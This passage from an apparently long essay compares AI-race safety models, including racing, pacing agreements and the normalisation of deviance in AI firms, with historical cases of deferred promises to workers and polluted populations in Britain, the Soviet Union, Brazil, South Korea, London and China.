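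An organisation's standards can also slip while it waits to keep a promise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. The burden of proof had shifted from managers showing that a flight was safe to engineers showing that it was unsafe. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

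Barkett and colleagues see similar pressures in AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Warnings may not reach the people who decide on releases. The companies also write and enforce their own frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. The paper's historical evidence is three famous disasters, which can help explain how standards slip but not show how often this ends badly. Still, a company whose standards had slipped might honestly report that it had kept its promise to be safe, because it now meant something weaker by "safe".

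### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition puts pressure on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

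Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

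or at full safety if that comes out above 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
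| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make each of these cases worse. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close can't put much effort into safety without endangering its lead.

In the model, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives safety of 0.2 and leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 gives complete safety. This supports part of the win-first argument, since the leader uses its lead to improve safety without having promised anyone that it would. But the lead has to be large, and the model stops when the first AI is built, so it doesn't cover what the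 winner does for other people afterwards.

One experiment offers weak evidence that people act more safely when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it less when they were ahead. The finding about being ahead comes from an exploratory analysis, run after the data had failed to support the planned hypotheses, and was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of that analysis. The players also risked only their own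 winnings, whereas an AI developer puts other people at risk.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

Instead of promising safety after the race, competitors could try pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two selfish firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

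The outcome depends on how that risk compares with the rewards of speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If the disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, there are two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last, because either firm would gain by racing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing.
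- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but all-out racing can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always raced.

In the middle range, both firms would usually do better by pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Each can keep to the agreed speed because the other will start racing if it sees a breach. Neither has to trust its rival's promises about what it will do after winning, since the agreement has to be worth keeping at every point in the race.

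Hidden capabilities weaken such an agreement. Firms often have more advanced models than they have released, so a rival may discover a breach only after a delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that cheats can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. For moderate risks, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay.

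Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which information raised the danger, reaches a different result because its teams choose only once. They can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can respond when they catch a rival cheating.

An agreement among more than two competitors works far better if it binds them all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. A single company that slowed to the same pace would achieve much less, because its rivals would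 slow only part of the way. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers.

### Why winners might keep their promises

Winning makes a promise of a fixed sum easier to afford. A benefit costing 20 takes a fifth of what a company with 100 has, but only a fiftieth once it has 1,000. A promise to give away a fifth of all profits takes the same share however rich the company becomes. A promise to slow down may become more expensive, because the company gives up more revenue with each month of delay.

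Knowledge may improve as well. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Gan fitted that figure to the scenario, but engineers do often find cheap ways to prevent harms they could once hardly prevent. Whether better knowledge outweighs Collingridge's dilemma depends on how quickly lock-in occurs.

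Reputation matters most to a promiser who will need help again. Suppose the company in the worked game expects further rounds, each worth 10 to it as long as the public still trusts it. Breaking the promise saves 20 now and loses 10 in every later round. If p is the chance that each round leads to another, keeping the promise pays when

10p/(1 − p) ≥ 20

which means that p must be at least two thirds. A decisive victory lowers that chance, because the winner may never need help again. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. The prospect of future dealings can't stop either from shooting the other in the back, because a dead man can't retaliate. This is awkward for the win-first argument. The more decisive the advantage in premise 1, the less reason the winner has to pay its debts as premise 5 requires.

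The growth that makes the promiser rich can also give the people who are waiting more power to enforce the promise. Workers may form unions while they wait, and Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the growth of cities can make the threat of revolt more frequent.

### What the historical cases can test

If these theories are right, winners should keep their promises more often under the following conditions.

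1. The winner still needs the claimants' work, votes, custom or goodwill after the trigger.
2. Someone the winner doesn't control can make breaking the promise cost more than keeping it.
3. The claimants gain some power of their own, such as the vote or a strong union, before the trigger or soon after it.
4. The claimants can see when the promise falls due and whether the winner has kept it.
5. The promise has become cheaper to keep during the wait, and lock-in hasn't closed off the ways of keeping it.

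It would count against the theories if a winner kept a promise that required a large sacrifice, made to people it no longer needed, when nobody could punish it for breaking its word. It would also count against them if a winner broke a promise that required little sacrifice, made to a well-organised group whose help it still needed.

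## Did industrial growth bring workers the fairness they were told to wait for?

Few workers in industrialising countries ever received a promise that those five conditions could test. More often they heard that growth would bring fairness by itself. The economist Simon Kuznets gave this view its best-known form in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*, a lecture he published in 1955. He suggested that inequality rises when a country begins to industrialise, levels off, and later falls. (Economists have since drawn the same curve for pollution.)

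Part of his reasoning is arithmetic. Suppose everybody in the countryside earns 1 and everybody in the towns earns 3. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has all the income. The coefficient is 0.15 when a tenth of the people live in towns, about 0.27 when a little over a third do, and 0.06 when nine tenths do. Inequality rises and then falls simply because people move, with no change in the law or in what either place pays.

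Kuznets had figures from the United States, England and Germany showing that inequality fell, but the earlier rise was largely conjecture. He described the paper as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation". He also attributed part of the fall to politics, arguing that the urban poor in democracies had won laws to protect themselves. Workers could therefore read the paper as a reason to wait for growth to reduce inequality, or as a reason to fight for laws that would.

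### Britain and Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, who later co-wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, accused England's industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), which names a period of British history after him, compares estimates of output per worker with the historian Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' earnings, adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow.

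Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later rise with one model. New machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose and took a larger share of national income. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with productivity. Population growth lengthened the pause because a growing workforce needed more equipment. When Allen removes population growth from his simulation, the pause almost disappears.

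This gives some support to people who told workers to wait. In the model, wages could not have kept pace with productivity from the start, because profits funded investment. But someone who began work at fifteen in 1800 was fifty-five by 1840. Some workers lost their trade altogether. Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1820 and a few thousand by 1860.

Historians disagree about the figures. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculated the rise in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 and got 39 per cent instead of 46. He also collected four estimates of how much real wages rose over the same years.

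| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using Feinstein's wages and his own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If the last estimate is right, there was no pause, and real wages rose slightly more than output per worker. Clark used builders' wages in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), and he disagrees with Feinstein mainly about prices. Allen compared their two price indices in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) and built a third from the best parts of each, which was much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that even Clark's index shows a pause, though a milder one. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates. Feinstein's conclusion was more pessimistic than his wage index. After allowing for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns, he found that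 the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to the abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

Economic historians also disagree about whether employers took a growing share of income. Crafts points out that a wage can be compared with the price of what workers buy or with the price of what they make. Cotton cloth and other manufactures were getting cheaper, so a wage that bought little more bread could still take up as large a share of the employer's revenue as before. By this measure, labour's share of national income rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44 per cent. The share going to profits also rose, mainly at the expense of landlords' rents. Crafts concludes that the period was marked more by slow progress than by progress for the rich,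 and he warns economists against using it as a precedent for rapid automation by AI. He also thinks workers did quite well in the circumstances, since population growth on that scale would in earlier times have cut real wages by about a quarter.

Shorter hours, by contrast, came through legislation. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve, and provided four inspectors for the whole country. Opponents of further limits had a reason for delay in the economist Nassau Senior's 1837 calculation that a cotton mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so losing an hour would ruin it. Parliament still passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, which limited women and young people under eighteen to ten hours a day. Some owners evaded it by working them in relays, until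 an Act of 1850 fixed the times of work and in return allowed ten and a half hours on weekdays. The mills survived, and Allen cites business records in which wool and worsted firms earned 12 to 16 per cent on their capital in the 1850s.

Most of the mill workers who campaigned for the ten-hour day had no vote, but they organised committees across the northern towns and had allies among landowning Tories, some of whom were angry with manufacturers over the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. Trade was slack when the ten-hour law passed in 1847, so many mills were already working short hours and the law cost them less than it would have in a boom. Growth may have helped too. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), the economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued that better machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing the use of child workers, and that the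 Acts mostly hastened the decline.

Unions and votes came too late to explain why wages began to rise around 1840. Parliament banned unions until 1824 and gave them secure legal standing only in 1871, and they had fewer than a million members in the late 1880s. Many working men in towns got the vote in 1867, and many in the countryside in 1884. Allen's model reproduces the shift to rising wages without including unions or elections. Unions may still have had some effect, and they probably mattered more later in the century. Votes are a more plausible explanation for the old-age pensions of 1908 and the sickness and unemployment insurance of 1911.

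We can't say whether British workers got what they were promised, because hardly anybody had promised them anything. Contemporaries made forecasts instead, and the most famous were gloomy. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected wages to stay flat, and after about 1840 they were wrong. The historian Thomas Macaulay did better. In 1830 he imagined fifty million people in the British Isles in 1930, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day. The population in 1930 was about 49 million, and they were far better off. But his forecast, like Keynes's, was about people living a century later, not the workers of his own time.

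### The Soviet Union and communism by 1980

The Soviet leadership demanded sacrifice as policy, whereas nobody had planned the long wait in Britain. In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, a speech to factory managers, Stalin (1931) answered calls to slow industrialisation by saying that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or go under. He argued that Russia's enemies, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese, had beaten it because it was backward.

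Stalin was making the win-first argument here, but he described speed as what the state owed workers and peasants, rather than as a reason to postpone what it owed them. He spoke at length about promises, but these were promises managers had made to the state. They had promised to raise industrial output by 31 to 32 per cent in 1930 and had achieved 25 per cent. For 1931 they were promising 45 per cent.

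Peasants suffered most. The Soviet state forced them into collective farms, deported about 1.8 million people it classed as rich peasants in 1930 and 1931, and took grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. The famine of 1932–33 killed an estimated five to nine million people, most of them peasants in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

Germany invaded ten years and four months after the speech. Soviet steel output had more than quadrupled since 1928, and Stalin's defenders say the country would otherwise have lost the war. Others doubt that industrialisation had to be so brutal. In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), the economist Anton Cheremukhin and colleagues compared the Soviet economy with a projection of tsarist trends. They estimated that Stalin's policies brought people a loss equivalent to 24 per cent of their consumption between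 1928 and 1940, and a gain of 16 per cent after 1941. By these estimates, someone who lived through both periods ended up slightly worse off, even without counting political repression, and the people who starved got none of the later gain.

A true deferred commitment came thirty years later. In October 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, leader of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU), told a party congress that the new Programme would repay the people's hardships a hundredfold. Heavy industry now existed, so the condition had been met, and the party would build communism "in the main" by 1980. He said the party could not decree communism earlier because people could take what they needed only when there was plenty of everything.

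Time's *Communists*, an article about the congress, called the Programme above all a propaganda document. *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, instead treats it as a social contract that citizens could check, because the party attached numbers and dates to it. The Programme promised that the Soviet Union would overtake American output per head by 1970, abolish personal taxes within five years and end the housing shortage. Almost 44 million people attended meetings about the draft. Khrushchev had warned the drafters against promises the party could not keep, but he insisted on the claim about overtaking America.

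The economic plans behind the Programme set targets for the national diet. The last column shows consumption in 1980 according to official Soviet statistics, which probably make the result look better than it was.

| Food per person per year | 1958 | Target | Official figure for 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 32 kg | 85 kg by 1975 | 58 kg |
| Eggs | 113 | 394 by 1975 | 239 |
| Vegetables | 74 kg | 148 kg by 1980 | 97 kg |
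| Fruit | 10 kg | 106 kg by 1980 | 38 kg |
| Sugar | 25 kg | 43 kg by 1980 | 44 kg |

People were eating much better than in 1958, but only sugar reached its target. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per head in 1970 was a little over a third of the American level.

The promise of communism by 1980 was broken, though parts of the Programme did better or met a different end. The promise to end the housing shortage by 1970 was only partly kept. The state built flats on an enormous scale, and millions of families moved out of shared ones, but the goal was "far from having been realized", according to 17 Moments in Soviet History's *Housing Construction under Khrushchev*. (Fokin and colleagues give the deadline as 1980.) The government also promised to abolish income tax, but in September 1962, before the change was due, it postponed it indefinitely and blamed the threat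 from abroad. It had used the same race to justify the workers' original sacrifices.

Fokin and colleagues argue that publishing the targets bound the leadership, because it could not revise them without admitting failure. Meat prices offer some evidence for this. When the government raised meat and butter prices in June 1962, workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk went on strike, and troops killed more than twenty of them. Afterwards the party kept the state price of meat unchanged until 1991, at a growing cost in subsidies. But the party could also draw attention away from the targets. By the 1970s officials spoke of "developed socialism", a stage that the country had already reached and that could last as long as necessary. Soviet citizens joked that the party had promised them communism in 1980 and given them the Olympic Games instead. When the CPSU (1986) revised the Programme,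 it still called communism the "ultimate goal" and claimed that events had confirmed the main propositions of 1961, but it set no new date.

### Brazil and the cake

Brazil's army took power in 1964. The slogan of its economic policy was that the cake had to grow before anyone could divide it. Brazilians usually credit the slogan to Antônio Delfim Netto, the finance minister from 1967 to 1974, though he denied having said it. From 1968 to 1973 the economy grew by about 11 per cent a year, and income per head rose by more than half.

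The slices became less equal, as the Gini coefficient shows.

| Year | Gini coefficient, Brazil |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.50 |
| 1970 | 0.57 |
| 1980 | 0.59 |
| 1989 | 0.63 |
| 2001 | 0.59 |
| 2014 | 0.52 |
| 2024 | 0.51 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first three come from censuses of individual incomes and the rest from surveys of household income per person. Household surveys also miss much of what the rich earn. Studies of tax records suggest that the top 1 per cent lost little or nothing in the years when the surveys show inequality falling.

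Economists began arguing about the rise in inequality as soon as the 1970 census came out. Carlos Langoni, whose study had the finance ministry's support, argued much as Kuznets had that growth had created demand for educated workers faster than schools could supply them, and that the gap would close in time. Albert Fishlow, an American economist, blamed the government. It had taken over unions, restricted strikes, and set wages by a formula that underestimated inflation, so the real minimum wage fell while the economy boomed. Both may be partly right, since Brazil did have few educated workers. But Pedro Ferreira de Souza later found from income-tax records that the richest 1 per cent increased their share of income soon after the coup, before the boom, which favours Fishlow's explanation.

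The slogan didn't say when workers would get their share, but 1973 is a reasonable choice for the earliest they could have asked for it, since the country had by then seen six years of extraordinary growth. President Médici himself said that the economy was doing well but the people were doing badly. The military government's next development plan, for 1975 to 1979, explicitly rejected the theory of waiting for the cake to grow, but inequality continued to rise.

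Metalworkers near São Paulo went on strike in 1978, 1979 and 1980, led by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and huge crowds demanded direct presidential elections in 1984. The army gave up power in 1985. That year illiterate adults, who were mostly poor, got the vote, and the constitution of 1988 created a right to free health care and set a minimum for rural pensions. Yet measured inequality peaked in 1989, during runaway inflation that hurt people without bank accounts most. Inequality began a sustained fall only around 2001. Economists attribute the fall to wider schooling, a much higher minimum wage and cash payments to poor families, notably the Bolsa Família programme, which Lula's government started in 2003.

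The military rulers left office without sharing out the gains from growth, so they broke their promise. If the promise bound Brazilian governments in general, it is fairer to say that it was kept in part, almost thirty years late. Even then, the surveys show inequality only returning to about its 1960 level, and a metalworker who was forty in 1973 was nearly seventy before inequality began to fall steadily.

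### South Korea and the summer of 1987

South Korea's generals also put growth before distribution, but they started with a much more equal country. Land reform around 1950 had broken up the large estates and turned most tenants into owners, and nearly all children went to primary school by the 1960s. The Gini coefficient was about 0.34 in 1965, rose to 0.39 in the late 1970s, and returned to about 0.34 by 1985. Real wages rose quickly for most of this time, so workers gained a good deal from growth even though the government repressed independent unions.

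Industrial growth did not bring South Korean workers decent conditions or a say in government. A 1953 labour law set an eight-hour day, but employers routinely ignored it. In November 1970 Jeon Tae-il, a garment worker, burned himself to death in Seoul, shouting that employers should obey the law. In 1986 manufacturing workers still averaged about 54 hours a week, one of the longest working weeks in the world.

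The generals had made one clear deferred commitment, and they broke it. When Park Chung-hee and his fellow officers seized power in 1961, they pledged to hand it over to honest civilian politicians and return to the army once they had finished their task. In 1963 Park left the army and ran for president. In 1972 he abolished direct presidential elections, and he ruled until the head of his intelligence service shot him in 1979. Another general, Chun Doo-hwan, then took over.

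Direct elections came back because of a mass revolt. In January 1987 police tortured a student to death, and in April Chun refused to change the constitution. In June hundreds of thousands of people protested in the streets. Chun considered using the army, but Seoul was due to host the Olympics the following year and the United States was urging restraint. On 29 June his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct elections. Workers then went on strike on a scale South Korea had never seen. Labour disputes rose from 276 in 1986 to more than 3,700 in 1987, and large pay rises followed.

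The revolt of 1987 cannot have caused South Korea's decisions to introduce a minimum wage and make health insurance universal, because both date from 1986. The legislature passed the minimum wage law that December, six months before the protests, and it took effect in January 1988. Compulsory health insurance had begun under Park in 1977 for companies with at least 500 workers, and the government gradually extended it to smaller ones. In 1986, Chun's government announced that it would extend coverage to the self-employed. Coverage reached those in rural areas in 1988 and those in cities in July 1989, which made it universal. Earlier pressure may have led to the 1986 decisions, since an opposition party had done unexpectedly well in the 1985 election and Chun's party had to prepare for another vote.

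Economic growth of more than 10 per cent a year made these concessions easier to afford, but wealth alone doesn't explain their timing. Singapore was more than twice as rich per head in 1987, and it had neither a minimum wage law nor a change of ruling party. The most likely explanation is that the fear of losing power determined when the concessions came.

South Korea kept its promise of "growth first, distribution later" to workers as a group, but late and largely under pressure. Many of the workers who had waited missed out. The national pension started only in 1988 and paid according to contributions, so workers who were already near retirement got little or nothing from it. In 2020 about 40 per cent of South Koreans over 65 were poor by the OECD's measure, the highest rate among its members, and many of them had worked in the factories of the 1960s and 1970s.

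### Growth or pressure?

In both Brazil and South Korea, soldiers took power in the early 1960s, restricted unions, achieved some of the fastest growth in the world and told workers that their share would come later. Brazil's inequality was already far higher at the start and kept rising for almost three decades, while South Korea's rose modestly and fell back within about ten years. If Kuznets's arithmetic had governed the outcome, the two paths would have been similar. Land and schooling account for much of the difference. A Korean farmer who owned his fields and could read could gain from growth in ways that a landless, illiterate Brazilian could not.

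Broader evidence also counts against Kuznets. In *New Ways of Looking at Old Issues* (1998), Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire found no support for his curve in about 90 per cent of the countries whose histories they checked. Comparing different countries at a single date does produce an inverted U, but partly because many middle-income countries were in Latin America, where inequality was high for older reasons. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty argued that even the fall Kuznets had measured came mostly from two world wars, the Depression and high taxes. The richest tenth of Americans received 45 to 50 per cent of income in the 1920s, under 35 per cent after the Second World War, and close to half again by the 2010s. Other economists find a smaller rebound, but few now believe that inequality falls by itself as a country gets richer.

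The pressure explanation also has weak points. Real wages rose in Britain after 1840 and in South Korea before 1987, while most workers had no vote or no free union. The vote also doesn't reliably make incomes more equal. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2015), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, found that countries collect more tax after becoming democratic but found no robust effect on inequality. Brazil fits that finding, since inequality there didn't begin a lasting fall until sixteen years after military rule ended.

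Industrial growth seems to have raised workers' wages, but their rights seem to have depended more on pressure. Employers who needed more workers had to pay them more, so wages could rise without anybody keeping a promise. Insurance, the vote and limits on working hours required a decision by people in power. In Britain, Brazil and South Korea, they usually made that decision when refusing had become risky or they had little to lose by agreeing. Soviet workers had decades of growth but no independent union or opposition party, and their rulers were able to let the 1980 deadline pass. If a government or an employer asks people to wait for higher pay, it therefore matters whether anyone will still need their work. If they are asked to wait for rights, it matters more whether they will be able to strike or vote when the time comes.

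## Did countries that polluted first clean up later?

Economists revived Kuznets's curve in the 1990s to describe pollution instead of inequality. According to the environmental Kuznets curve, pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, levels off, and falls once people are rich enough to want clean air and pay for it. Wilfred Beckerman wrote in 1992 that becoming rich was "the best – and probably the only – way" for most countries to get a decent environment. Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues (2002) report that some policymakers in developing countries took such research as advice to grow first and clean up afterwards. The curve is only a forecast, but a government that relies on it leaves people breathing dirty air until pollution falls.

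### The curve and its critics

Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger first drew the curve in 1991, during the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Environmentalists feared that growth from free trade would damage Mexico's environment. Grossman and Krueger compared cities around the world and found that air pollution tended to peak at roughly Mexico's level of income, so they expected further growth to reduce pollution there.

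*Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger 1994; journal version 1995) extended the study to 14 measures of air and water quality. The readings came from an international monitoring network and covered smoke and sulfur dioxide in cities, and sewage, oxygen levels and heavy metals in rivers. Grossman and Krueger compared each reading with the country's income per head in that year and the three years before, using a formula that allowed pollution to rise, fall and rise again as income grew. Most kinds of pollution got worse and then better, usually starting to improve before income reached $8,000 a head in 1985 prices. Sulfur dioxide peaked at about $4,100 and smoke at about $6,200, but cadmium in rivers peaked at about $11,600.

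Grossman and Krueger suggested that the improvement came about because richer citizens had demanded stricter rules, and did not think it was automatic. Torras and Boyce (1998) still worried that politicians would treat pollution as a temporary problem that growth would solve, as believers in "trickle-down" economics had treated inequality.

The economist David Stern has been one of the curve's most persistent critics. Stern, in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004), judged that the results had "a very flimsy statistical foundation". Most later studies fitted a simple formula, where E is pollution per person, Y is income per person, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data:

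ln E = a + b ln Y + c (ln Y)²

If b is positive and c is negative, pollution peaks at an income of exp(−b/2c). With b at 8.5, the peak is at about $4,900 if c is −0.5 and about $41,000 if c is −0.4, so a small error in c can greatly change the estimated peak.

The turning point also depends heavily on which places a study covers and what it measures. Stern's *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2003) collected estimates for sulfur, including these four.

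| What the study measured | Turning point, 1990 dollars a head |
|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide in city air, up to 32 countries | $4,800–6,000 |
| Sulfur emissions, 22 rich and 8 developing countries | $10,400–10,600 |
| Sulfur emissions, US states, 1929–94 | $22,700 |
| Sulfur emissions, 73 countries, 1960–90 | $101,200 |

City air can improve while a country's total emissions are still rising, because factories and power stations move out of town. The turning point, the income at which emissions would start to fall, was $101,200. This was so far above any country's income that emissions in effect rose with income.

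Incomes and emissions also both drift over time, which can produce a convincing pattern by chance. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) describes an experiment in which two researchers generated unrelated drifting series and found an "environmental Kuznets curve" in 40 per cent of cases. Other economists reran Grossman and Krueger's analysis on an updated version of the same data and found that reasonable changes to the method moved the turning points or made them disappear.

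Stern's explanation is that growth raises emissions at every level of income, while cleaner technology gradually lowers them everywhere. Suppose that each 1 per cent of growth adds 0.9 per cent to emissions, and better technology removes 1.5 per cent a year. Emissions then fall by 0.6 per cent a year in a rich country growing at 1 per cent, and rise by 5.7 per cent a year in a middle-income country growing at 8 per cent. A comparison of the two countries would show something like the downward half of the curve, even though growth pushed emissions up in both.

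The evidence for the curve is stronger for local air pollution. Stern's 2015 analysis found a curve for concentrations of fine particles, with an imprecisely estimated turning point near the average income, but not for emissions of sulfur or carbon dioxide. *The environmental Kuznets curve* (1997), an earlier comparison of many pollutants, found meaningful curves only for local air pollution.

### London

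Londoners had complained about coal smoke for centuries, and the city had laws against it. *The Curse of the Chimney* (1909), an editorial in a medical journal, criticized the authorities for enforcing them laxly. In 1921 a government committee recommended stronger measures. Two years later the London County Council declined to press for a new law, saying that smoke was a matter for the borough councils. According to the editorial *Smoke and Health* (1923), smoky fogs caused "a heavy death-roll" every year, and the council's decision had probably "postponed indefinitely" any legislation for London.

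In December 1952, cold, still air trapped smoke over London for five days. The government at first counted about 4,000 deaths, and a health ministry report blamed influenza for the high death rate of the following months. Later research found that influenza could explain only part of those deaths. *A chronology of global air quality* (Fowler, Brimblecombe and colleagues, 2020) puts the toll at about 12,000.

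Ministers were more concerned with housing, industry and recovery from the war than with the smog. Britain was exporting its best coal to earn foreign currency while households burned cheap, dusty coal. The prime minister, Winston Churchill, never commented publicly on the smog, according to National Geographic. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, suggested a committee to his colleagues, writing that "we cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy."

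The committee called for a new law, and Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, introduced a bill. He withdrew it in 1955 when the government promised one of its own, which became the Clean Air Act of 1956. The Act banned dark smoke from chimneys and let councils create zones where households could burn only smokeless fuel. Public money covered most of the cost of converting fireplaces.

Concentrations of smoke and sulfur dioxide in London fell by 60 per cent between 1962 and 1975. The Clean Air Act of 1956 may not have caused all of this decline. Smoke had begun to fall before the Act as people switched to gas and electricity, and the geographers Andris Auliciems and Ian Burton argued in 1973 that much of the later fall would have happened without it.

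Some of the pollution also moved elsewhere. Britain replaced small urban power stations with huge rural ones, many with chimneys 200 metres high, and national sulfur emissions kept rising into the 1960s. The wind carried sulfur to Scandinavia, where acid rain killed fish in lakes and rivers. Norwegians and Swedes had no vote in Britain, and in 1985 the British government refused to join an agreement to cut sulfur emissions by 30 per cent. Fowler and colleagues recount that no large new British power station had equipment to remove sulfur dioxide until 1988. Britain has since cut its sulfur dioxide emissions by about 98 per cent from their 1970 level, so Scandinavians got relief, but decades later than Londoners.

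### China

Chinese officials often said that their country must avoid the Western path of "pollute first, clean up later", but China followed that path for about thirty years. It had an environmental protection law from 1979, but local officials were promoted mainly for economic growth. The pollution did great harm. For decades the government gave free or cheap coal for winter heating to cities north of the Huai River but not to those south of it. In a 2017 study, Avraham Ebenstein and colleagues compared places on either side of the river and estimated that the dirtier air just north of it shortened lives by about three years.

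In January 2013 the smog in Beijing was so thick that the US embassy's monitor gave readings far above the top of its scale. The embassy had published its measurements since 2008, and Chinese internet users had campaigned for official figures on PM2.5, particles small enough to enter deep into the lungs. The government had just begun to publish these figures for 74 cities. In September 2013 it issued a plan with targets for 2017, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution.

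| Region | Promised cut in PM2.5, 2013–17 | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | 25% | 39.6% |
| Yangtze delta | 20% | 34.3% |
| Pearl River delta | 15% | 27.7% |

The government therefore kept this promise on time, unlike the Soviet promise of communism by 1980. But the cleanup caused hardship for some poorer people. In the winter of 2017, officials in Hebei removed coal stoves before connecting gas supplies, leaving some homes and schools without heat.

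Local officials in China had a motive to falsify their pollution readings, but satellite data also show a large fall. Researchers at the University of Chicago estimate that fine-particle pollution across the country fell by about 41 per cent between 2013 and 2022. In Beijing, the annual average fell from 89.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 30.5 in 2024.

China's average PM2.5 level for January to September 2026, the latest available, was 24.9 micrograms per cubic metre, 3.9 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%* (2026). That is about five times the World Health Organization's annual guideline, even though it leaves out the last three months of the year, when heating makes the air worse. In the region around Beijing, the average rose by 12.1 per cent to 37 micrograms.

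### What set off the clean-ups?

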